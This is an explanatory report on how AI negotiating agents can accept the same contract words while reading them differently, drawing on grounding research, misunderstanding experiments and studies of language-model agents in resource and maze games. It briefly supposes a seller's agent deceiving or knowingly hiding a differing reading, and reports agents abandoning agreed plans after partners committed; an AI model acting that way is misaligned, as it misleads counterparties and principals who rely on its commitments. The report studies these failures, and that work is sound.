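# Detecting hidden disagreement between AI negotiators before a binding commitment

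## What is a hidden disagreement between negotiators?

Two negotiators have a hidden disagreement when they accept the same words but take them to require different things, and at least one of them does not know that their interpretations differ. People have always made deals like this, but companies have begun to let AI agents bargain and buy for them, so two agents can now conclude a deal without a person reading it first. The practical question is whether the agents can detect the disagreement themselves before the deal binds anyone.

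An AI agent in this sense is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) inside software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act and look at the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes agents this way. The principal is the person or organisation the agent negotiates for, and the counterparty is the other side. An agent has no legal existence of its own, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* points out, so it cannot be liable for what it agrees to, and the consequences normally fall on its principal.

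### One phrase, two readings

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on 1,000 sensors for $50,000, "delivered within 10 days" of an order placed on Monday 1 March 2027. The buyer counts calendar days and takes this to mean that the sensors will arrive by Thursday 11 March. The seller counts business days and takes it to mean that it must hand them to a carrier by Monday 15 March. Both interpretations are plausible. If the seller hands the sensors over on Friday 12 March and they arrive on Tuesday 16 March, the buyer will consider them five days late, while the seller will think it met the deadline a business day early.

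If the sensors had arrived on 9 March, both sides would have been satisfied, and neither would have learned that they had agreed to different things. So a deal that goes smoothly is weak evidence that the parties understood each other.

The phrase is ambiguous in two ways, and clarifying only one is not enough to prevent a disagreement. "Delivered" can mean arrival or handover, and "days" can mean calendar days or business days. If the agents notice only the second ambiguity and settle on business days, the buyer will expect the sensors to arrive by 15 March, while the seller will still plan to hand them to a carrier by that date. If the sensors then arrive on 16 March, the agents will still disagree about whether they were delivered on time.

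A party's reading of a term is what that party takes the term to require. The reading shows in how the party would apply the term to particular cases, such as the shipment of 12 March. Definitions are a poorer guide, because both agents might define "delivered" as "when delivery is complete" and still apply it differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) takes the same approach to software agents. Its protocol tests whether agents respond alike to the same observable events, instead of assuming that they mean the same thing by a shared word.

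A text is ambiguous if it allows more than one reasonable reading. Here the term also covers vague words such as "promptly", which have an unclear boundary rather than two clear senses. An ambiguous text need not cause any harm. For this reason, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a synthesis of work from nine fields, distinguishes ambiguity, which belongs to the message, from misunderstanding, which happens only when somebody picks a different meaning. If both agents had counted business days from the start, "10 days" would have been just as ambiguous, but they would not have disagreed.

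Abbaschian also gives a formal criterion. Let M be the meaning the speaker wanted to convey, M′ the meaning the listener reconstructed, and d a measure of the distance between them. A misunderstanding occurs when

d(M, M′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the point at which the difference becomes material: it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. Abbaschian does not specify d or τ any further, so this is a way of organising the idea and not yet something one can compute. It also needs a small change for contracts. "Delivered within 10 days" may have come from a template that neither agent wrote, in which case there is no speaker whose intention could count as the correct one. The comparison that matters is between the buyer's reading and the seller's. What does carry over is that τ depends on consequences and not on whether anyone notices.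 The two sensor readings differ materially on 1 March, since they are different commitments, even if the goods later turn up on the 9th.

Negotiators with a hidden disagreement lack what linguists and philosophers call common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation believe and also take each other to believe. Herbert Clark's chapter *Common Ground* (1996) traces the technical notion to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in 1978, who built on earlier accounts of common knowledge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* illustrates it with Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to be common ground, each must expect to meet there and also believe that they both expect it.

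The sensor agents fail this test because their expectations differ. Each assumes that the other shares its expectation, so both believe they have common ground. Grounding means establishing that the other side has understood something well enough for the purpose at hand. A simple "OK" may be enough for a three-dollar purchase but far too little for a delivery date that a factory depends on.

Agents from different organisations may disagree without noticing because they use the same words with different operational meanings, which Reid and colleagues call "semantic divergence". Putting the terms into a structured form does not remove this divergence, because a field labelled "deadline" can mean one thing to the agent that fills it in and another to the agent that reads it. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure silent because each agent acts on its own interpretation.

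### Where agents already make deals

In most commercial negotiations by AI in 2026, an agent negotiates with a person. The best-known case is Pactum, whose agents negotiate payment terms and price discounts with Walmart's suppliers (Procurement Magazine, 2026). Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers' side is still human, and they regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Maersk and Vodafone as other users of AI negotiators and describes the resulting terms as binding.

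The sensor order is about the size of purchase that companies use these systems for. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement-agent company Lio, said in October 2026 that before agents, companies did not care about purchases under $50,000 because they had nobody free to negotiate them. According to 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Keil's customers start by having a person approve each round, then widen the agent's authority as they come to trust it. Keil is a vendor describing his own product, but it is plausible that small deals, which never had much human review, are the first to lose it.

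Buying without haggling has gone further. In May 2026 AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced an interface through which a customer's software can accept offers and manage agreements on its marketplace. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that in November AWS added tools that let companies pre-authorise agents to buy within a budget and under set rules. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge, told Shao that each company decides how much to hand over. He said that companies comfortable with letting agents buy a certain category of product "100% independently" should let them, because speed matters most. An executive at the compliance company Vanta, quoted in the same article, expected a human to stay involved in deals of seven figures and above.

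Deals with an AI agent on each side are mainly demonstrations so far. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and closed deals without human approval, though Anthropic adds that it doesn't think agents should operate this way in the real world. In June 2026 two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that two AI agents, each with a legal entity formed around it, had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo and linked it to code that tracks the contract's performance. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* and iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) both rely on the companies' own account.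 The agents reportedly settled scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, which are the kind of terms that two parties can read differently.

These cases show that agents can reach deals, but they don't measure how often the two sides meant the same thing. Anthropic surveyed its participants about fairness and satisfaction but did not compare what each agent thought it had agreed to.

### What it is easily confused with

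When sensors arrive on 16 March, one can't tell from the delivery alone what went wrong beforehand. To determine whether a hidden disagreement was the cause, one has to know what each side thought the terms required when it accepted them.

Suppose the buyer had insisted on arrival by 11 March and the seller had refused to promise anything before the 16th. That is open conflict over terms, and it is the ordinary business of negotiation. Both sides know where they differ and can bargain about it or walk away. (Abbaschian reserves the word "disagreement" for cases like this, where the listener understands a message correctly and then rejects it. A hidden disagreement is what Abbaschian would call an undetected misunderstanding, at least where neither side has noticed.)

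A broken promise differs from a hidden disagreement because both agents understand the terms the same way. For example, both understand that the sensors must arrive by 11 March, but the seller ships late because another customer offered more. Asking what "delivered" meant would not have prevented this, but a penalty for lateness might have. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of language-model agents that negotiate over shared resources, labels the two failures separately. In one round, labelled "misaligned mental models", the agents held incompatible ideas of what a project required, and each treated its own version as authoritative. In another, labelled "agreement abandonment", an agent announced a plan built around one material and then put most of its allocation into a different one without renegotiating. The study could draw on the agents' private reasoning as well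 as their messages and final allocations, whereas a real counterparty normally sees only the messages and, later, the delivery.

Lying involves an intention to create a false belief. If the seller's agent writes that the sensors will be at the buyer's door on 11 March, knowing that they won't, it has deceived the buyer about a fact, though both sides may understand the sentence perfectly well. Silence is harder to classify. Suppose a seller's agent realises that the buyer is counting calendar days, says nothing, and accepts. This is still a hidden disagreement, because the readings differ and the buyer does not know it. But the seller's agent is knowingly concealing the difference, so checks that rely on both sides answering honestly will work much less well.

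The hardest case to distinguish from a hidden disagreement is a gap that neither side considered. Suppose 900 sensors arrive on 9 March and the other 100 a week later, and neither agent had thought about partial delivery. Then there was no disagreement to uncover, and a question about it would lead the agents to write a new term instead of exposing two existing readings. But each agent will still give an answer if asked, and the answers may conflict. With people, one can look for signs that they were already relying on a reading. For example, a buyer who has scheduled production for 12 March was clearly expecting the full order by then. A language model will answer almost any question, so a single answer does not show whether the agent had a reading before it was asked. An answer that stays the same across several differently worded questions is better evidence, though far from conclusive.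 The distinction may not matter much to the negotiators, since a conflict over partial delivery is worth settling before signing either way.

### When the agents agree and a principal does not

The buyer and its agent, treated so far as one party, can also disagree with each other. Suppose both agents read "delivered within 10 days" as handover to a carrier within ten business days. They could question each other at length and find nothing wrong, but the buyer's factory manager, who wrote "we need these within 10 days" in the instructions to the buyer's agent, expects the sensors on the factory floor on 11 March.

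Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while running. They think this gap is wider than the one between an employer and an employee, because an agent does not automatically know an organisation's standards and may interpret unstated assumptions in ways no employee would.

In a harmless example from Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic concedes that a human probably would not have made this purchase. The company had built each agent's instructions from an interview of less than ten minutes, and the participants could not step in once trading began. There is no sign that the two agents misunderstood each other about the snowboard or the price.

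A deal between two agents involves up to four readings, one for each agent and one for each principal. Comparing the agents' readings checks only whether the agents agree with each other, and that may be the easiest agreement to reach. Reid and colleagues warn that counterparties are likely to use the same few commercial models, and models with the same training tend to share blind spots. In the Project Deal market whose trades people carried out, every agent ran on the same version of Claude. Two copies of one model may well read "10 days" the same way, which is some evidence of the model's habits but little evidence of what either principal needs.

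### Why the moment before commitment matters

A binding commitment is an agreement that a party cannot leave without penalty. The law can make an agreement binding, as with a signed contract, and so can code, such as a program that releases a $50,000 payment as soon as a carrier scans a shipment. A party can also bind itself by doing something that nobody can undo, such as building sensors to a specification that no other customer would want.

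On the morning of 1 March, before either agent accepts, they can deal with the difference over delivery in a few messages. The buyer's agent asks whether the sensors will arrive by the 11th, and the seller's agent replies that it had planned to ship by the 15th. They can then price a faster carrier or move the date, and the buyer can still go to another supplier. If nobody notices the difference, by 12 March the buyer has turned the other suppliers away and has a production line waiting, while the seller believes it is ahead of schedule. Each principal can sincerely maintain that its agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues expect this kind of deadlock in such disputes, and a court may have to decide which interpretation applies, or whether there was a contract at all. They also stress that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, its own organisation cannot reverse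 it alone. Any recourse depends on cooperation, a dispute procedure or the law, all of which are far slower than the agents were.

Discovering the disagreement early may end a deal that would have worked out. For example, the seller might be unable to promise 11 March even though the sensors were going to arrive on the 9th. But if nobody had asked, the buyer would have been relying on luck without knowing it, and the seller would have carried a liability it had not included in its price.

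Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation windows for high-value commitments, a set period in which a principal can still withdraw. A window gives the parties more time to find a hidden disagreement, but it helps only if someone looks for one while the window is open. In the sensor order, nothing will look wrong to either side until the buyer's deadline passes on 11 March, unless the seller happens to send a shipping schedule.

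## Why do people who misunderstand each other often fail to notice?

People often miss a misunderstanding because the usual signs of understanding, such as an "OK" or a sensible reply, look the same whether or not both sides mean the same thing. Almost all the evidence in this section comes from people, few of whom were negotiating. The only evidence from language models is a 2026 experiment in which they judged conversations between two people.

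### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) illustrates grounding with a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", and she answers "no" only after Alan says "yeah". Alan spoke the whole question at the start, but he didn't succeed in asking it until Barbara understood him.

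Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer modelled this in 1989 as a two-phase process. In the presentation phase, Alan produces an utterance for Barbara to consider. In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives Alan evidence that she believes she understands it, and expects him to believe so too. Her "have a car?" belongs to the acceptance phase, which ends once she answers his question and Alan takes her answer as evidence that she understood.

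Barbara can only report what she believes. If she finds a meaning that makes sense to her but isn't the one Alan intended, she will accept the utterance in good faith, and both phases will be complete.

According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", continued attention, or a reply that fits what came before, rather than simply taking silence as understanding. Clark and Brennan regard a fitting reply as excellent evidence in ordinary conversation. Accepting it as evidence also keeps conversations finite, because they would never end if every acknowledgement needed another.

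People aim only for a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They also try to keep their combined effort low, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. Saying something rough and letting the other person ask about it is often quicker than working out a perfect sentence, as long as the listener can tell when to ask.

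In the sensor order, suppose the seller's agent offers delivery within 10 days and the buyer's agent replies, "Agreed. Which account should we pay into?" By the standards of conversation, this reply is strong evidence of understanding because it accepts the offer and moves to a fitting next step, so the agents can sensibly go on to discuss payment. But the contract also has to settle whether the seller is late on 12 March, when the sensors are with a carrier and the buyer's factory has none. The reply doesn't help with that, because the buyer's agent would have written it whether it was counting calendar days or business days.

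People check more carefully when they know that a detail matters. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Repetition works well for digits, but it wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding in the sensor clause, because both agents already have the words right. Describing the same thing differently is more useful. When one speaker in Clark and Brennan's examples mentioned a young gentleman from the park, the other asked, "Joe Wright you mean?" The buyer could similarly ask, "So they'll be here by Thursday the 11th?" But people tend to ask such questions when they already suspect a problem, and neither agent has reason to suspect one in "10 days".

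### How well people judge whether they were understood

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly of the University of Chicago measured how well speakers can tell whether they have been understood. In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read out 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", trying to convey one assigned meaning of each. The listener then chose between the meanings. Speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, they thought they had got the meaning across 72% of the time, but they had done so 61% of the time.

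The press accounts seem to have one number the wrong way round. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, and the Chicago Maroon both report that speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong 46% of the time. But the totals add up only if speakers thought they had been understood on 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and thought they had failed on 12% of the sentences that listeners understood. (46% of 39% is 18%, and 88% of 61% is 54%, which add up to the 72% of sentences that speakers thought had been understood.) On that basis, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong about one time in four.

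The result for listeners matters even more for negotiators. Listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. A listener who says "agreed" is expressing confidence, and in this experiment the speaker could not have used that confidence to tell whether the listener had understood.

Keysar and Henly also played the recordings to 37 other people, who knew what each speaker was trying to convey. Unlike the speakers, these overhearers didn't overestimate how often listeners had understood; their estimate was 56% of the time. Keysar thinks speakers overestimate partly because speaking takes effort and partly because they know which pauses and stresses they put in. The error rates won't carry over to ordinary conversation, because the listeners couldn't ask questions. On the other hand, the experimenter told the speakers that everything they said was ambiguous,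 a warning people don't get in ordinary conversation.

Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment with Chinese speakers that found a larger gap. Listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning 85% of the time, but they were right only 44% of the time. Speakers guessed that listeners had understood them 70% of the time. Americans who didn't know Chinese also overestimated how much they had understood from recordings of the same speakers.

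Professionals make similar mistakes at work. *The Illusion of Understanding* describes a study of hospital interns who handed over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern considered most important. The interns still rated the quality of the handovers highly.

### Why contract language makes it worse

Two people can use a word in the same way for years and still disagree about an unusual case. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, illustrate this with an older study of the word "lie" by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. All 67 participants agreed that Moe lied when he ate a cake and denied it. They split over a football fan who called in sick to go to a game and then turned out to have food poisoning. 57% said he had lied, 31% said he hadn't and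 12% couldn't decide. Most people had a definite view, although the average answer was close to the middle of the scale, which makes it look as if everyone was unsure.

Most deliveries are easy cases, like sensors that reach the factory early, so a buyer and a seller could trade for years without finding out that they mean different things by "delivered".

People also tend to assume that others see things as they do, which psychologists call false consensus bias. In one experiment that Solan and colleagues cite, students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37% preferred brown. In another, warning participants about the bias beforehand made no significant difference.

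Solan and colleagues tested for the same bias in contracts, using insurance disputes over which courts had disagreed. They asked, for example, whether a person injured by sandblasting equipment had been injured by "pollution". Laypeople disagreed with each other, and so did judges. People in both groups overestimated how many others shared their view, whichever side it favoured. The experiments show that when people read a contract differently, those on both sides are likely to think theirs is the normal reading. The experiments can't show how often contract language divides people, because the researchers chose clauses that had already led to disputes.

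Some ambiguities are easy to see once somebody points them out. If two people called Bill are in the room, nobody will deny that "Bill" could mean either of them. "Days" in the sensor contract is like this. "Delivered" could be harder, because a buyer might insist that no reasonable person would call goods still on a lorry "delivered". Someone who can't see that another reading is possible has no reason to ask about it.

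### What happens when people can ask

The HCRC Map Task, a collection of conversations recorded around 1990, is a better test of ordinary dialogue because the participants could talk as much as they liked. One person, the giver, described a route on a map so that another, the follower, could draw it on a second map. Neither could see the other's map, and the maps differed slightly. For example, a landmark might appear twice on the giver's map but only once on the follower's.

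*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) records what each person in all 128 conversations took each mention of a landmark to refer to. In one conversation, the giver's map had two places called "vast meadow", and the giver meant the lower one. The follower asked, "a vast meadow?", and the giver confirmed it. But the follower was looking at the upper meadow, the only one on the follower's map. Because the question repeated the ambiguous name, the giver could truthfully answer "yes" without either of them finding out that they meant different meadows.

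The follower then said the meadow was just below the blacksmith's. This was true only of the upper meadow, and the giver accepted it. For a while both meant the same meadow. Later the giver mentioned the lower one again, and the follower couldn't place it.

Li and colleagues counted 239 misunderstandings among 13,077 mentions, or 1.8%. In another 26% of mentions, the listener, who could be either the giver or the follower, had not clearly settled on a landmark. The misunderstanding rate was 12.0% for landmarks that appeared twice on one map, but only 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use the term "silent divergence" for cases where both people carry on confidently with different landmarks in mind.

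Labelling errors make the overall rate of misunderstanding less certain. Li and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to label the conversations, and a human check of 504 mentions found at least one error in 5.6% of them, three times the rate of misunderstanding itself. GPT-5 could also see both maps, which may have made it worse at detecting confusion. In one case, the giver mistook the end of the route for the start and the two people misunderstood each other for almost half the conversation, but GPT-5 missed this from the beginning. Still, I would not expect labelling errors to account for a gap as large as the one between 12.0% and 0.2%.

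The participants were also cooperating and had no reason to hide what they meant, which is not always true of negotiators.

### Why repair doesn't catch everything

In conversation research, a repair is a turn that corrects or checks a possible misunderstanding. In a 2015 survey of twelve languages, cited by Abbaschian, Dingemanse and colleagues found that people start a repair about every 1.4 minutes on average. This is good evidence that people quickly deal with problems they notice. It can't show how much they miss, because a misunderstanding that nobody notices never leads to a repair.

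Abbaschian gives one example of a misunderstanding that was noticed and one that wasn't. When a mother asked Claire to "switch that off", she meant the television, but Claire thought she meant the oven alarm. The mother corrected her in the next turn. At Tenerife airport in 1977, a captain radioed that his aircraft was "at takeoff", meaning that it had started its takeoff run. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. Fog hid the runway and the next few words on the radio fitted both meanings, so neither noticed the misunderstanding before the aircraft hit another one, killing 583 people.

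Abbaschian describes detection as a matter of probability. Let μ be 1 if there is a material misunderstanding and 0 if there isn't, and let O be everything that a party has been able to observe so far. The party detects the misunderstanding when

Pr(μ = 1 | O) ≥ γ,

where γ is the level of suspicion at which the party acts. This is separate from the threshold τ, which determines whether the difference is big enough to matter.

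Suppose the buyer's agent begins with a 10% suspicion that the seller reads the delivery clause differently. The seller would write "agreed" under either reading, so that reply should leave the suspicion at 10%. If the seller instead writes "we'll hand them to the carrier on the 15th", the suspicion should jump to nearly 100%. A reply helps the buyer detect a misunderstanding only if sellers with different readings would write different things, and they usually send the same friendly confirmation.

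A bigger misunderstanding can therefore be easier to notice. If the seller had understood "10 months", its questions about storage and price would soon have sounded odd, whereas a difference of a few days leads to no odd questions.

### Which causes apply to language models

Abbaschian sorts the causes of misunderstanding into eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly create a difference in meaning, two mainly make an existing difference worse, and one determines whether anyone finds the difference. The table applies them to the sensor order.

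| Mechanism | Main effect | Example in the sensor order |
|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | Creates a difference | The buyer's manager never decided whether the deadline was for arrival or dispatch |
| Common-ground overestimation | Creates a difference | Each agent assumes that everyone counts days the way it does |
| Perspective-taking failure | Creates a difference | The seller knows that the factory runs at weekends but still counts only business days |
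| Encoding ambiguity | Creates a difference | "Delivered" fits both arrival and handover |
| Channel and medium distortion | Makes it worse | An order form cuts off the note "to our door" |
| Referential misalignment | Creates a difference | "The usual warehouse" means a different building to each side |
| Presupposition mismatch | Creates a difference | "Use the same carrier again" assumes an earlier order that the seller has no record of |
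| Pragmatic inference failure | Creates a difference | The seller writes "the 11th is tight", meaning no, and the buyer takes it as a yes |
| Illocutionary force mismatch | Creates a difference | The buyer asks whether 1,200 sensors would be possible, and the seller treats this as an order |
| Attributional distortion | Makes it worse | The buyer takes a short answer as rudeness and stops asking questions |
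| Repair failure | Leaves it hidden | Nobody asks which days count |

Abbaschian built this list from existing research and has not measured how common each mechanism is. Independent researchers have also not yet shown that they would sort the same cases the same way.

Several of these causes don't depend on human psychology. "Delivered" is ambiguous whoever reads it, software can misread a truncated form as easily as a person can, and an agent can't recover a decision that its principal never made. Two agents with different records can also take "the usual warehouse" to mean different buildings, much as the Map Task participants did with the meadow.

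Other explanations fit people better than AI agents. An agent that sends text can't overestimate how well its pauses and stress convey its meaning, so Keysar's account of why speakers are overconfident doesn't apply directly. Embarrassment about asking a basic question should also matter less. An agent can ask an extra question with very little effort, so it has less reason to stop at "agreed", although a principal who tells it to close deals quickly could still push it to stop there.

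Human habits still matter when a person negotiates with an agent, as Walmart's suppliers do. Corti and Gillespie (2016), as described by Abbaschian, found in an experiment that people tried less often to repair misunderstandings when they knew a machine had produced the words they were answering. Conversational software was much weaker then, so people may behave differently now.

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models overestimate common ground. They gave Map Task conversations to five small open models that can process images as well as text, and asked whether the person giving directions and the person following them meant the same landmark. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B in the most detail. It answered "yes" 52% of the time when given only the text of the conversation, and 73% of the time when also given both maps. Its overall accuracy improved with the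 maps, but it became worse at spotting cases where the two people had not reached a shared understanding. Li and colleagues conclude that it treated a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people had already agreed on it.

A negotiator normally sees only its own side's information, so the test with one map is the closest to its position. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 26% of the 239 misunderstandings when it had the conversation and the follower's map, compared with 47% when it had no map. Having one side's map made it more likely to assume that the other side's was the same.

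But Qwen3-VL-4B, from the same family, became more cautious when it received the maps. All five models were far smaller than the leading commercial models, and they judged other people's conversations without being able to ask questions. The experiment shows that a language model can mistake what two parties could share for what they have established, but an agent that is party to the deal might do better or worse.

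## How often do AI negotiators misread each other?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often AI negotiators agree to a term they interpret differently. The closest figure comes from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, by Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins of Stanford University, in which pairs of agents worked from incompatible beliefs in 21.4% of rounds. That figure includes disagreements the agents voiced but failed to settle, so it isn't a rate of hidden disagreement. Most of the other evidence comes from agents that write code, solve mazes or answer questions together and have no opposing interests.

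### The resource game

In the Stanford game, two agents buy from a shared supply, such as 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has $18 to spend and three private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. One project, for example, needed one stone and five wood and earned 9 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, the round is void and both score nothing. The messages aren't binding, but an agent can't take back an order, so ordering works like a small binding commitment.

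Each agent's instructions are to maximise its own points. The researchers varied how much the two sides' interests clash, using the ratio

M/C,

where M is the most the two agents can earn together, and C is the sum of what each could earn if it had the whole supply to itself. At 1.0, both can get their best result at once. At 0.5, they can earn only half of that sum between them.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. Each pairing played ten games in each of 12 conditions, for a total of 720 four-round games, or 2,880 rounds.

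Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, because the researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone, on the first attempt, when it could see both sides' projects. Scores rose when the models could exchange messages. In the most competitive games, copies of the same model playing each other earned 18.0% of the best possible joint score without messages and 63.2% with them. Even when their interests were fully compatible, messages raised the score from 56.8% to 87.2%.

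Talking helped a great deal, and 81.7% of games contained at least one round with the best possible joint result. But 15.7% of all rounds still ended void, many of them after the agents had apparently agreed on who would buy what.

### What the agents misunderstood

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers had language models read the transcripts and label each round. A round counts as having "misaligned mental models" if both agents make concrete claims, proposals or orders that reveal incompatible assumptions about the rules, the supply or each other's projects, and they don't resolve the mismatch in that round. Ordinary competition for the same gold doesn't count.

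In the round mentioned earlier, where each agent trusted its own version of a project, one agent said that project_c required two stone, and its partner replied that it needed five gold. Both were right about their own projects. The game gives each agent a private list of projects, and both lists use the names project_a, project_b and project_c, so "project_c" referred to two different projects. Both agents had even been told that the other party had different projects.

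The agents could see that their claims clashed, so this was not a silent misunderstanding, but they missed the reason. Each thought the other was wrong about one project, when they were talking about two different projects. In another game, an agent objected that its partner's project list didn't match its own rule sheet. It at least looked for the source of the mismatch by asking which set of rules the partner was using.

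One pair cleared up a similar confusion. An agent proposed a split in which its partner would run project_b with two gold and three wood. The partner replied that its own project_b needed one gold and six wood, and stated which quantities it could buy alongside the first agent's order. The first agent accepted, and the pair achieved the best possible joint result for the round. It helped that the partner corrected the project's requirements and also restated the plan in quantities, which meant the same thing to both agents.

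The labelling models found this kind of recovery in 23.8% of rounds, but that figure is probably too high. In 40 rounds that humans also annotated, Claude Opus 4.6, which assigned the recovery label, found recovery in 40.0%, while the human annotators found it in 15.0%. Their agreement on recovery was only 0.30 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

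Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labeled rounds for misaligned mental models, often picked different rounds than the humans did (kappa = 0.53). Their totals were close, though. Gemini applied the label to 37.5% of the 40 rounds checked, and the humans applied it to 40.0%. The overall rate of 21.4% could therefore be roughly right even if many individual labels are wrong, but 40 rounds is a small sample.

### Understanding the plan and then dropping it

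An agent can also understand its partner and then fail to do what they agreed. In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner, GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini accepted and ordered its agreed share. The first agent then worked out its order from scratch, noticed that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and ordered all 10. Together they had ordered 12 wood from a supply of 10, so both scored nothing.

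Both agents had meant the same numbers, but in its private reasoning the first agent noted only roughly how much stone its partner would take and left out the two wood. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia". In another round, an agent offered to take six stone, waited until its partner had ordered on that basis, and then announced that it would take ten. This looks more like a change of mind than forgetting, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated the two.

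Gemini found agreement abandonment, the label for broken plans, in 17.1% of rounds, with a kappa of 0.63 against the human annotations.

To test whether missing information caused the agents' problems, the researchers ran another 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could read both project lists before talking. The table compares the two labels in those games and in the main experiment.

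| Rounds | Misaligned mental models | Agreement abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,880 rounds | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Best possible joint result | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| Valid, but a worse joint result | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Void | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| Qwen and GPT-5 mini, private project lists | 37.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen and GPT-5 mini, both lists visible to both | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Showing the agents both lists almost eliminated misaligned mental models but barely changed how often the agents abandoned agreements. If the two problems had a common cause, both would probably have fallen, so they need different remedies. One remedy for abandoned agreements might be a record of the agreement that the agent must consult before it acts.

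Part of the fall from 37.5% to 1.0% is almost automatic, because the researchers gave the agents the facts they had been getting wrong. Real negotiators can rarely do the same. For example, a buyer that reveals the highest price it would pay weakens its own position. Even a complete exchange of facts might not show how the sensor seller interprets "delivered", unless it included a shipping schedule.

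The agents could have got much of this information by talking. In the main experiment, they volunteered details of their projects in 55.7% of rounds. The researchers suggest that a model may give more weight to information in its instructions than to the same information in a partner's message. That would be sensible when the partner might be lying, but it would also make an honest explanation less effective at correcting a misreading.

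Removing the misreadings did not reliably improve the plans overall. Void rounds fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, but the share of rounds with the best possible joint result also fell, from 52.9% to 50.0%. With everything visible from the start, the agents tended to settle on an early plan and stick to it. When they had a chance to improve a poor but valid allocation, they repeated it 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%.

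Smaller experiments changed the agents' instructions instead. In 20 competitive games between Qwen and Claude, instructions to share project details first reduced void rounds from 28.7% to 17.5%. But when the agents were told to reason about the other side's goals, the share of rounds with the best joint result fell from 20.7% to 16.3%. Twenty games are too few to establish much, but the results suggest that reasoning harder about a counterparty doesn't replace getting information from it.

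*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that AI negotiators often inferred the other side's preferences well but still made proposals that worked against each other. In one exchange about a car, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller countered by offering accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Neither had misread the other's figures, but they failed to combine their offers into a trade that could resolve their open conflict.

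*When Plans Collide*, a related paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention to divide joint planning into three stages. Agents must learn what they need to know about each other, commit to one shared plan, and act on it. Pairs failed at every stage. They disclosed too little, accepted proposals before they had enough information, and abandoned agreed plans when it was time to act. The game closely matches the Stanford one, so the paper is better treated as further analysis of the same problem than as independent confirmation.

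### When agents explain a contradiction away

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a hidden disagreement between AI agents. It tested 32 models by giving two agents the same six-by-six maze, with different squares hidden from each. The agents had to share what they could see and agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, even when the lone model had to combine the same two partial maps.

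In one attempt, two agents running on Grok 3 wrote coordinates in different orders, one with the row first and the other with the column first. They compared the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5), but this did not reveal the mismatch because those coordinates are the same in either order. The first agent then suggested moving to (1,2), which was open on its map. The second replied that (1,2) was a wall, but it was referring to a different square.

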